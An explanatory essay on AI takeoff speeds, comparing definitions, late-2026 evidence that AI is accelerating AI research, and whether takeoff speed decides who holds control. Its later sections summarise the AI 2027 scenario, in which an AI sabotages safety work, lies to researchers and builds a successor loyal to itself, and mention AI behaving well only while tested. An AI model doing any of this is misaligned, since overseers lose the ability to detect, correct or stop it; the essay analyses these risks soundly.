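# Gradual versus fast AI takeoff: what each would mean for human welfare and human control

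## What do "gradual", "moderate" and "fast" takeoff mean?

AI takeoff is the period between AI reaching roughly human-level ability and AI far exceeding people in almost all areas. Nobody knows how long it would last, and researchers discuss possibilities ranging from minutes to centuries. The length seems to matter a great deal, because a takeoff lasting years might give people time to notice problems, pass laws and undo mistakes, while a parliament might not meet at all during one that lasts a week. But extra time is useful only to people who still have influence, and some researchers expect people to lose theirs during a slow takeoff too, as AI gradually takes over jobs and people delegate more decisions to it. It is therefore unclear whether a slower takeoff would leave people better off and in charge, or mostly change the way they lose out.

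This question is hard to answer partly because people use the terms differently. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett (2020) complained that people would argue for "slow" or "fast" takeoff, but when he asked what they meant, they would describe something quite different from what he had assumed.

Takeoff is the period between human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people in virtually every intellectual task. Definitions of AGI vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collects several. One covers systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A stricter one requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks,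 including learning new skills. Someone who uses the looser definition will predict a longer takeoff than someone who uses the stricter one, even if both expect the same events. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, thinks people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a weaker version in mind, which lengthens the takeoff they predict.

### Bostrom's classes and his formula

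The standard classes come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. These classes are rough, since a three-week takeoff would fall between moderate and fast. Bostrom cared about how long a takeoff lasts because that limits what anyone could do in response.

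He also offered a simple model of what sets the speed, which Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, summarised for a reading group:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Without numbers, the formula is close to a tautology. In 2023 the blog Astral Codex Ten reproduced a set of estimates from Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They are out of date as a forecast but fine as an illustration.

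Suppose 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years. That is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. Suppose also that the easy ideas run out, so that by the time human-level AI arrives a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. The same 20,000 people would now need 200 years. But the computers that trained the human-level system can also run it, and Davidson reckoned that a tenth of their capacity would support about 100 million copies, each as productive as a person. Those copies would get through 4 million researcher-years in about two weeks. (Davidson wrote "~1 months", which is longer than the division gives.)

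Doubling the software's efficiency feeds back into research because the same machines can then run 200 million copies. If the next doubling is no harder than the last, it takes one week, the one after takes half a week, and in theory the whole series finishes within a month. If each doubling is twice as hard as the one before, the extra copies exactly offset the extra difficulty, and progress holds at one doubling every two weeks. If each is four times as hard, the next doubling takes four weeks, the one after takes eight, and progress slows. Researchers call the accelerating case an intelligence explosion. Whether it happens depends on how quickly recalcitrance rises compared with effort, and on whether 100 million copies can really work in parallel or would mostly be idle while training runs finish and chip factories are built.

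Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which a system does most of its own improving. He expected effort to rise even before then, because human-level AI would attract money and talent, and recalcitrance to hold steady or fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but that a slow one "cannot be excluded" (quoted in Brundage, 2015, *Taking superintelligence seriously*).

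Grace did not think the argument held, and her doubts apply to the run-up to crossover. She gave the example of Google making web search 10% faster. Its own staff benefit, but they spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, so the company's next improvement arrives only about 0.05% sooner. A tool can therefore improve its makers' work for a long time before this feedback speeds up progress much. She also looked at renewable energy, where public funding had jumped sharply around 1980, and found surprisingly little sign of the jump in measures of technical progress, so more effort does not reliably bring proportionally faster progress.

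### Measuring takeoff by its effects

"Human-level" and "superintelligent" are hard to define, so several later writers have measured takeoff by its effects on the world. In the best-known attempt, *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a "slow takeoff", by which he meant acceleration spread across the economy rather than a sudden breakthrough by a small group. He calls takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

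Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff involves extreme growth. A four-year doubling of world output means growth of about 19% a year. In the historical table in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), the fastest doubling took fifteen years and the most recent took nineteen. A slow takeoff would still fit the historical pattern of acceleration. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, world output has almost never doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times that number. The two apparent exceptions both ended by 3000 BC, when the data are thin, and one coincides with the beginning of farming.

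A commenter under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* applied the test to the simplest case, where AI output just adds to human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces as much as people do, because the total then goes from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI produced next to nothing and the total was about one unit, so with a little growth in human output, a four-year doubling has already finished and takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only half as much as people. The total has then risen by only about half in four years, so takeoff is fast. Both worlds would be chaotic, and the label depends on whether AI output grows slightly more or slightly less than threefold a year.

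Christiano chose this measure because he thought the real disagreement was over what comes before very powerful AI. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he described planning for a world "where everything is already going crazy" because weaker systems have transformed it. His opponents pictured a world much like 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on everyone else.

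Davidson uses output as a measure but acknowledges its drawbacks. Dangerous abilities could exist long before they show up in economic statistics. A shortage of machinery can also hold output back. In Davidson's growth model, an unlimited supply of AI thinking raises world output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay as they are. So he mainly estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earn doing them, to AI that could automate all of them.

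Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology. One "year of progress" is the average amount that scientists and engineers have improved batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and so on per year over the past twenty years. If AI took over all the intellectual work in those fields in 2028, the question is how many years of progress they would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI spends some months improving itself with little physical effect, then develops in months, weeks or even days what would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback has to run through chips, factories and robots as well as software, so physical changes show up earlier and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Cotra suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will speed research up modestly or just keep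 it from stagnating.

This shows a disagreement that isn't visible in forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Two people can both expect human-level AI in 2028 but differ by centuries' worth of technological progress in what they expect by 2030.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord measured the same transition as Bostrom but divided its possible speeds into two categories, with no middle one.

| Author | What the author measures | "Slow" | "Fast" |
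|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Decades or centuries | Minutes to days ("moderate": months or years) |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Time from near-human-level AI to AI far beyond people in almost all areas | Years or decades | Months, weeks or days |
| Christiano | Growth of world output | A four-year doubling finishes before the first one-year doubling | The one-year doubling comes first |
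| Cotra | Years of physical-technology progress per calendar year | An unrecognisable world within years | Centuries of progress in months, weeks or days |

Bostrom would call a takeoff of either six months or three years moderate. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call six months fast and three years slow, and three years could easily count as slow for Christiano and Cotra too. Davidson's model belongs to the camp that argues for slow takeoff, yet Astral Codex Ten reports that his best guess for the time from AGI to superintelligence was one to twelve months. Someone who hears "takeoff will probably be slow" and thinks of Bostrom will expect it to take decades, when the speaker may mean that the world economy is about to grow faster than it ever has. It is safest to use "slow", "moderate" and "fast" only for Bostrom's three lengths, to give the time in months or years where an author means something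 else, and to call a takeoff "gradual" if it lasts years or longer without sudden jumps.

### Speed, continuity and adoption

Speed is how long takeoff lasts, and continuity is whether capability rises smoothly or in jumps. A takeoff can be both continuous and fast. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, since each point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but very steep. A takeoff could also be discontinuous but slow overall, if a single insight lifted AI from well below human level to human level in a week and progress to superintelligence then took thirty years.

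People confuse these terms largely because Christiano's "slow" came to mean "smooth". The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that a smooth takeoff may well be quicker in calendar time than a sudden one. If weaker systems are useful, they speed up research, and stronger systems come sooner. A sudden takeoff requires the weaker systems to be fairly useless, so researchers get less help from them before the jump. Christiano had made the same point in 2018 under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", and he and Yudkowsky began with it when they later argued over his essay.

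A continuous takeoff gives people weaker systems to study and smaller accidents to learn from, while a longer takeoff gives them time to act on the lessons. If a takeoff were continuous but lasted only four months, people would get many warnings but have almost no time to act on them.

Growth in AI's capabilities is also separate from its adoption in workplaces, armies and government offices. Davidson distinguishes "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff" and says either can be faster than the other. AI might improve enormously in a year, but regulation, safety concerns and missing equipment might hold back its use for decades. Or capabilities might grow steadily while rules keep AI out of the economy altogether, until a system that does not share human aims takes power by force and AI has its whole impact at once.

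Long delays have some historical precedent. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after firms first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around electricity. AI researchers tend to forecast capability and economists tend to forecast adoption, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. The public would be in a difficult position if progress were rapid inside a few companies but there were little outside them, because daily life would look much the same until those companies decided to release what they had.

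### Welfare and control

Human welfare is how well people's lives go, including their income, health and safety. Human control is people's ability to decide what happens to their society and to reverse decisions they regret. The two have often risen and fallen together in the past, but a takeoff could increase one while reducing the other.

Suppose a government hands its budget, planning and hospital management to AI systems that do the work better than officials did. Incomes double and waiting lists disappear. Twenty years later, nobody at the finance ministry can follow the reasoning behind a budget, the officials who knew how to manage without the systems have retired, and switching the systems off would wreck services that everyone relies on. Welfare has risen but human control has fallen, even though nobody seized power and parliament still votes on the budget. Zvi says of this kind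 of arrangement, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, that people who hold control in name but cannot exercise it have lost it.

Suppose the voters of that country decide they want control back. They retrain officials, simplify the budget until people can understand it, and take the hospitals away from the AI systems one region at a time. After ten years, they can again change course when they dislike where the country is heading. They are also poorer, the waiting lists have returned, and some patients die whom the AI systems would have saved.

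## How fast is AI progress moving at the end of 2026?

Takeoff starts with human-level AI, and at the end of 2026 AI is still too uneven to meet most definitions of it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) remarks in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics, but can't do the work of a video editor. Progress toward human-level AI has sped up, though, at least at one leading company, and AI seems to be causing much of the speed-up. That makes a takeoff lasting months look more likely than it did a year ago, but how much more likely depends on a few numbers that are hard to estimate.

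### Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled

The best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

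Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

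When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the speed-up is not real. It also suggested that other companies may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's own trend may be the better guide.

The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum scores on them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the AI research abilities of publicly available models are also rising quickly and getting harder to measure. Public models also give outsiders a less clear picture of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone looking only at these models could see steady progress apart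 from a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that the cause isn't faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Earlier in the year, Todd had thought it was too soon to tell whether progress was accelerating, partly because Mythos was a single data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

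Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One candidate is reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The cause matters because a new technique may give only a temporary boost, whereas AI that does research could start an intelligence explosion.

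Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its reasons for attributing the speed-up mainly to AI. Outsiders therefore have more evidence about how fast progress is than about what is causing it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the 80% is too high. Researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to train finished models, and he reasons that Anthropic would have bought more of this research compute as AI made its staff faster. In one model he uses, software progress is proportional to:

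labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI triples research labour and research compute stays the same, software progress becomes about 1.8 times as fast. If the company also triples its research compute, progress becomes three times as fast, but less than half of the gain comes from AI's labour. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration when he includes the effect of extra compute.

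Whether the gain came from more computers or better software affects how fast a takeoff could be. If each improvement requires more chips, progress can go only as fast as companies can obtain them. If better software is enough, the acceleration could continue on machines they already own. This difference matters even though AI arguably caused the whole gain, since the company bought the computers because AI had made them more useful.

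### Why 1.7 is a large number

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI's contribution alone makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. The update comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. A quick calculation gives about the same figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raises the rate to about 1.7 times.

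This is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Researchers improve software, but AI also gets better because companies train it on more computers, and faster researchers don't speed that up. They also have to wait for experiments to run.

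Suppose half of past progress came from software and half from training compute. Suppose also that researchers and experiments matter equally to software progress, so that software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making researchers 1.7 times as productive would then speed up software progress by about 30% and overall progress by only 15%. To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, software would have to improve 2.4 times as fast, which would take nearly six times as much labour.

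Cotra estimates that a full doubling of progress would at first require four to nine times as much labour. She settles on roughly ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done per hour as one person.

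The answer depends on how much a gain in staff productivity is assumed to speed up AI progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold speed-up of staff would be enough to double the pace of progress. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take about ten times the uplift it was then observing, which Redwood Research took to mean a speed-up of around fortyfold. On Anthropic's assumptions, even a large gain in productivity would barely affect the pace of AI progress.

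Direct evidence of how much faster people work is mixed:

- Anthropic staff say informally that internal models make them about twelve times as productive, which fits Cotra's estimate.
- In a survey by METR (2026), published in May, respondents put the median gain in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times, and the gain in speed at 3 times. METR suspected that even these figures were too high.
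- Anthropic contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.
- At OpenAI, researchers are using far more AI, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off, according to Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a pseudonymous reading of charts that OpenAI published.

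The OpenAI figures are what we would expect if computing power were becoming the limit, but researchers might also be running the same number of experiments and getting more from each. Kwa's calculation gives a minimum, so the actual gain could be threefold or tenfold. Only the informal reports from Anthropic come near the speed-up that Cotra's model requires, and people who have reorganized their whole working day around a tool can't easily judge how they would have done without it.

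### Forecasts for 2027

Lifland and colleagues now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, this means a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than its AI ones. Under the same assumption, they give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both forecasts came true, AI would go from taking over its own research to surpassing people generally in less than a year, which Bostrom would call a moderate takeoff.

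This was an abrupt change. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had shortened its forecasts only slightly. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Even with his assumptions, their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November.

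An outcome that was very unlikely under the model seems to have happened, so either the model or the measurement could be wrong. If the all-developer figure of 1.4 is more accurate, and AI again accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. That would not be very surprising, since according to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year.

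The group checked its forecast in several ways. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", its skill in choosing what to investigate, puts the arrival of a superhuman researcher between July and September 2027. A projection of the share of Anthropic's research that AI already does gives late 2027, and one based on self-reported productivity gives mid-2028. When the forecasters keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 figure, the median is February 2027. These methods draw heavily on the same company's recent data, and some use METR's estimate itself, so their agreement supports the forecast less than it appears to.

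The group's record is mixed too. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, but scores on a leading coding benchmark and AI's contribution to AI research were well behind. At 65% of the original pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to push it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. With data up to July, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and they now place AI's contribution to AI research five months ahead of the scenario.

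Others accept METR's finding but draw weaker conclusions from it. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence.

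For that to happen, better AI has to supply more research labour, the labour has to speed up research as a whole, and the research has to yield better AI, with each round coming faster than the last. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe. On the second link, he argues that extra labour has already doubled progress without faster growth in compute, which rules out the view that a compute shortage would cancel almost all of the benefit. A shortage could still slow progress later. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic greatly expanded its research compute, then labour did not produce the doubling by itself, and even this limited conclusion is less secure.

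Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual. Interviewed by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence, by which he meant AI powerful enough to overthrow a government, will exist within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and considerably higher if companies skip precautions that would delay them.

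Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who appears with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), is more sceptical. He doubts that better software on a roughly fixed stock of computers could produce something like ten years of progress in six months. He gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both men think even the lower probability is high enough to demand a serious plan.

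### Why the economy hasn't taken off

This acceleration is not obvious in economic statistics. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026) gives the annual rate of US growth in the third quarter of 2026. That is fast for a rich country, but business investment in the AI build-out contributed to it, and building a data centre adds to output whether or not the centre is later put to good use. If AI were transforming ordinary work, one would expect to see the effect in productivity. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

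These numbers are far below the growth of about 19% a year in Christiano's "slow" takeoff. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and world output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition.

AI capability can grow faster than the economy. AI is strongest where a computer can check the result, and such work is a small part of what people do. Patel puts information technology at 1% of the economy, and well-specified coding at a small fraction of that. If AI doubled the output of an industry that size, total output would rise by only 1%. Anthropic can also use a model as soon as it works, while an insurer has to wait for its release, check that it complies with the rules, connect it to old databases and persuade staff to work differently.

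AI research is unusually easy to check. A developer can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. Patel therefore thinks narrow progress in AI research will lead to AI that is good at nearly everything, and he expects superintelligence by 2030. One of his critics, Cindy Wu, replies that most of the difficulty is in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game. If she is right, AI could get much better at improving scores without improving as much at running a company or negotiating a treaty.

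Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks it can verify and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence, and they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

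Weak productivity growth fits their position, but it isn't much evidence against an intelligence explosion. A company could automate its own research even if no hospital or bank reorganised. Conversely, doubling the pace of research at Anthropic doesn't mean incomes will soon rise faster. The argument about institutions is weakest if AI becomes good enough to do whole jobs and redesign organisations around itself, because people would no longer set the pace of reorganisation.

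Revenue gives an earlier sign of adoption than productivity does. Fortune (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company took in $17 billion that quarter, but that its quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47%. Todd had suggested that Anthropic's growth might slow once it caught up with OpenAI. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, so the slowdown is weak evidence that customers are losing interest.

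The coming year should help settle some of this. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the video game platform Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, which would be impressive but leave most work to people. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year. If Anthropic's pace rises well above twice its old rate without a matching expansion of research compute, Erdil's doubts about software will be harder to defend. If it stays at twice the old rate while AI makes researchers steadily more productive, a shortage of computing power or of easy ideas is probably limiting it. In either case, productivity growth could stay near 2% for most of the year.

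## Does the speed of takeoff decide who ends up in control?

Who ends up in control depends partly on the speed of takeoff, but also heavily on whether the leading developer's advances stay private and who gets to use its best systems. The main reason to fear a fast takeoff is that, if AI companies automate their research soon, the people supervising them may have weeks to catch mistakes they would once have had years to catch. But a slow takeoff could also leave one company or a handful of officials with overwhelming power, and many evenly matched competitors could lose control together.

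### How a fast takeoff could end human control

People keep control of most technologies by correcting them. When a bridge collapses, investigators find out why and engineers change the design. This takes time, and METR's staff needed eleven weeks to assess one company. If AI were advancing at a hundred times its normal pace, it would make about 21 years of progress in those eleven weeks, and the assessment would describe systems the company had long since replaced.

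Some mistakes may also be impossible to correct. Developers try out safety methods on weak systems, where a failure does little harm, and then rely on the same methods for stronger ones. But a system that could overpower people might also be able to recognise a test and behave well until it was over. The first system that dangerous would then be the first real trial of the methods, and if they failed, developers might not get another chance. A slower takeoff would give researchers more time with systems just below that level, which they could still switch off if something went wrong.

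A developer that suspects its system of hiding something may carry on because a pause would let a competitor catch up. If the developer keeps its lead, its system may soon be stronger than anything that could restrain it. Bostrom called this position a decisive strategic advantage. Zvi mentions drone swarms and decisive cyber weapons as possible military forms of this advantage. A company, a government, or an AI system that no longer obeyed its developer could hold it.

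### The two endings of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) turned these steps into a story. They intended it as a forecast rather than a recommendation, and 2027 was the year they thought most likely, not their median. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded success at tasks but could check its honesty only in narrow areas, so it pursues success and treats its other instructions as red tape. In the autumn of 2027, researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work. With a Chinese company, DeepCent, two months behind, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

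In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials, and December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have regained control, though hardly anyone notices. Over the next two years, poverty and most diseases disappear, and people without jobs receive a luxurious income. In 2029, the American and Chinese AI systems arrange a peace treaty, really a bargain between the two of them, under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 holds all the power, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone because people are in the way of its factories.

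In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, questions the copies separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds a replacement that reasons in readable English. This system speeds up research only twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead. To compensate, the president shuts down the rival American projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. By April 2028 the company has a superintelligence, Safer-4, that does what its overseers want.

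Those overseers are ten to twenty technology executives and government officials, including the president. They leave the 2028 election mostly fair, but an appendix to *AI 2027* argues that the arrangement can't last, because the committee must eventually either hand its power to democratic institutions or use its AI to subvert them. The appendix treats both outcomes as plausible. China's government loses power in either case, because its own AI secretly trades that power away to Safer-4. Most people become much richer, but whether they also end up in control depends on what the committee does.

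In both endings of AI 2027, vastly superhuman AI exists by the middle of 2028, so the overall speed hardly differs. The outcome depends on whether OpenBrain backtracks for a few months while people can still understand its systems. AI 2027 acknowledges that its slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. In that ending, AI systems write most of Safer-4's safety tests, and the human researchers know they have "just one shot" because they could not detect a failure in time.

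### What is a lead worth?

OpenBrain's two-month lead would be trivial in most industries. Even a six-month lead rarely decides a war at the normal pace of technological progress, but at a hundred times that pace it amounts to fifty years of technology, which could easily be enough. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910.

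The leader is fifty years ahead only after six full months at the hundredfold pace, so the gap is smaller while progress is still accelerating. Progress may also run out. Another appendix to *AI 2027* gives the example of a field in which ordinary research would reach its limits after five to ten years. Research at a hundred times the pace would reach them in 18 to 37 days, and a rival six months behind would reach them six months later. The leader would have to use its advantage within those six months or lose it, unless it had also found ways to improve chips, robots or weapons.

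*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a less extreme figure. Davidson gives a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, nine times the recent pace. A company four months ahead would then be as far ahead of its rival as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, which struggled to stay on topic for a page. The company would have an enormous advantage in planning, persuasion and hacking, but it would not immediately have a decades-long lead in weapons, because someone would still have to build them.

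### Could one project outrun the world?

The fifty-year figure assumes that the leader doesn't share the source of its acceleration. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 about whether that could happen.

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself, uses each generation of tools to build the next, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

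The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long head start on one of the most powerful technologies of the century, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

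Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve his team's abilities. He called the missing factor "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own further improvement. A mouse makes an engineer slightly faster, but AI that does AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. His precedent was the human brain, which let one species take over the world. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AI systems should accumulate more advantage than human teams with good tools. He also pointed out that farming and industry had left competitors much less unequal than the origin of life had, and thought this was mainly because information had become much harder to keep secret.

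Events since then give each of them some support. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, and some of the systems involved are internal models that rivals can't use. This looks like the beginning of Yudkowsky's feedback loop. But rivals still learn from each other's ideas. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques for its R1 model, and that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to imitate merely by announcing it with a graph of its performance.

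### Could a slow takeoff also produce a decisive lead?

In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of a gradual takeoff, in which the future is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread across many projects. He argued that there was still at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI system would be able to take over the world if it chose to.

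His argument starts from the claim that a 30-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era. Steamships with iron hulls made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and one ship of a new type could often have sunk every ship of the old type. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months, which is not unusual for a technology company today. (Kokotajlo also wrote that six months would be worth 15–150 years. At those speeds it is 5–50.)

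The leader would have to keep its discoveries secret for long enough to use them. Kokotajlo thought this feasible, because leaks and spying depend on people and wouldn't speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to make a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a company can keep secrets much more easily than a whole economy can.

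He later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, they stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, but the distance between them grows. The same happens with companies if each speeds up through its own discoveries. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, most of the acceleration is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance then grows a little, while the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

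For a company that starts six months ahead, the two extremes look like this:

| Pace of progress | Each company speeds up through its own discoveries | Both speed up through shared discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months ahead, worth half a year of technology | 6 months ahead, worth half a year of technology |
| 10 times normal | 6 months ahead, worth 5 years | 18 days ahead, worth half a year |
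| 100 times normal | 6 months ahead, worth 50 years | Less than 2 days ahead, worth half a year |

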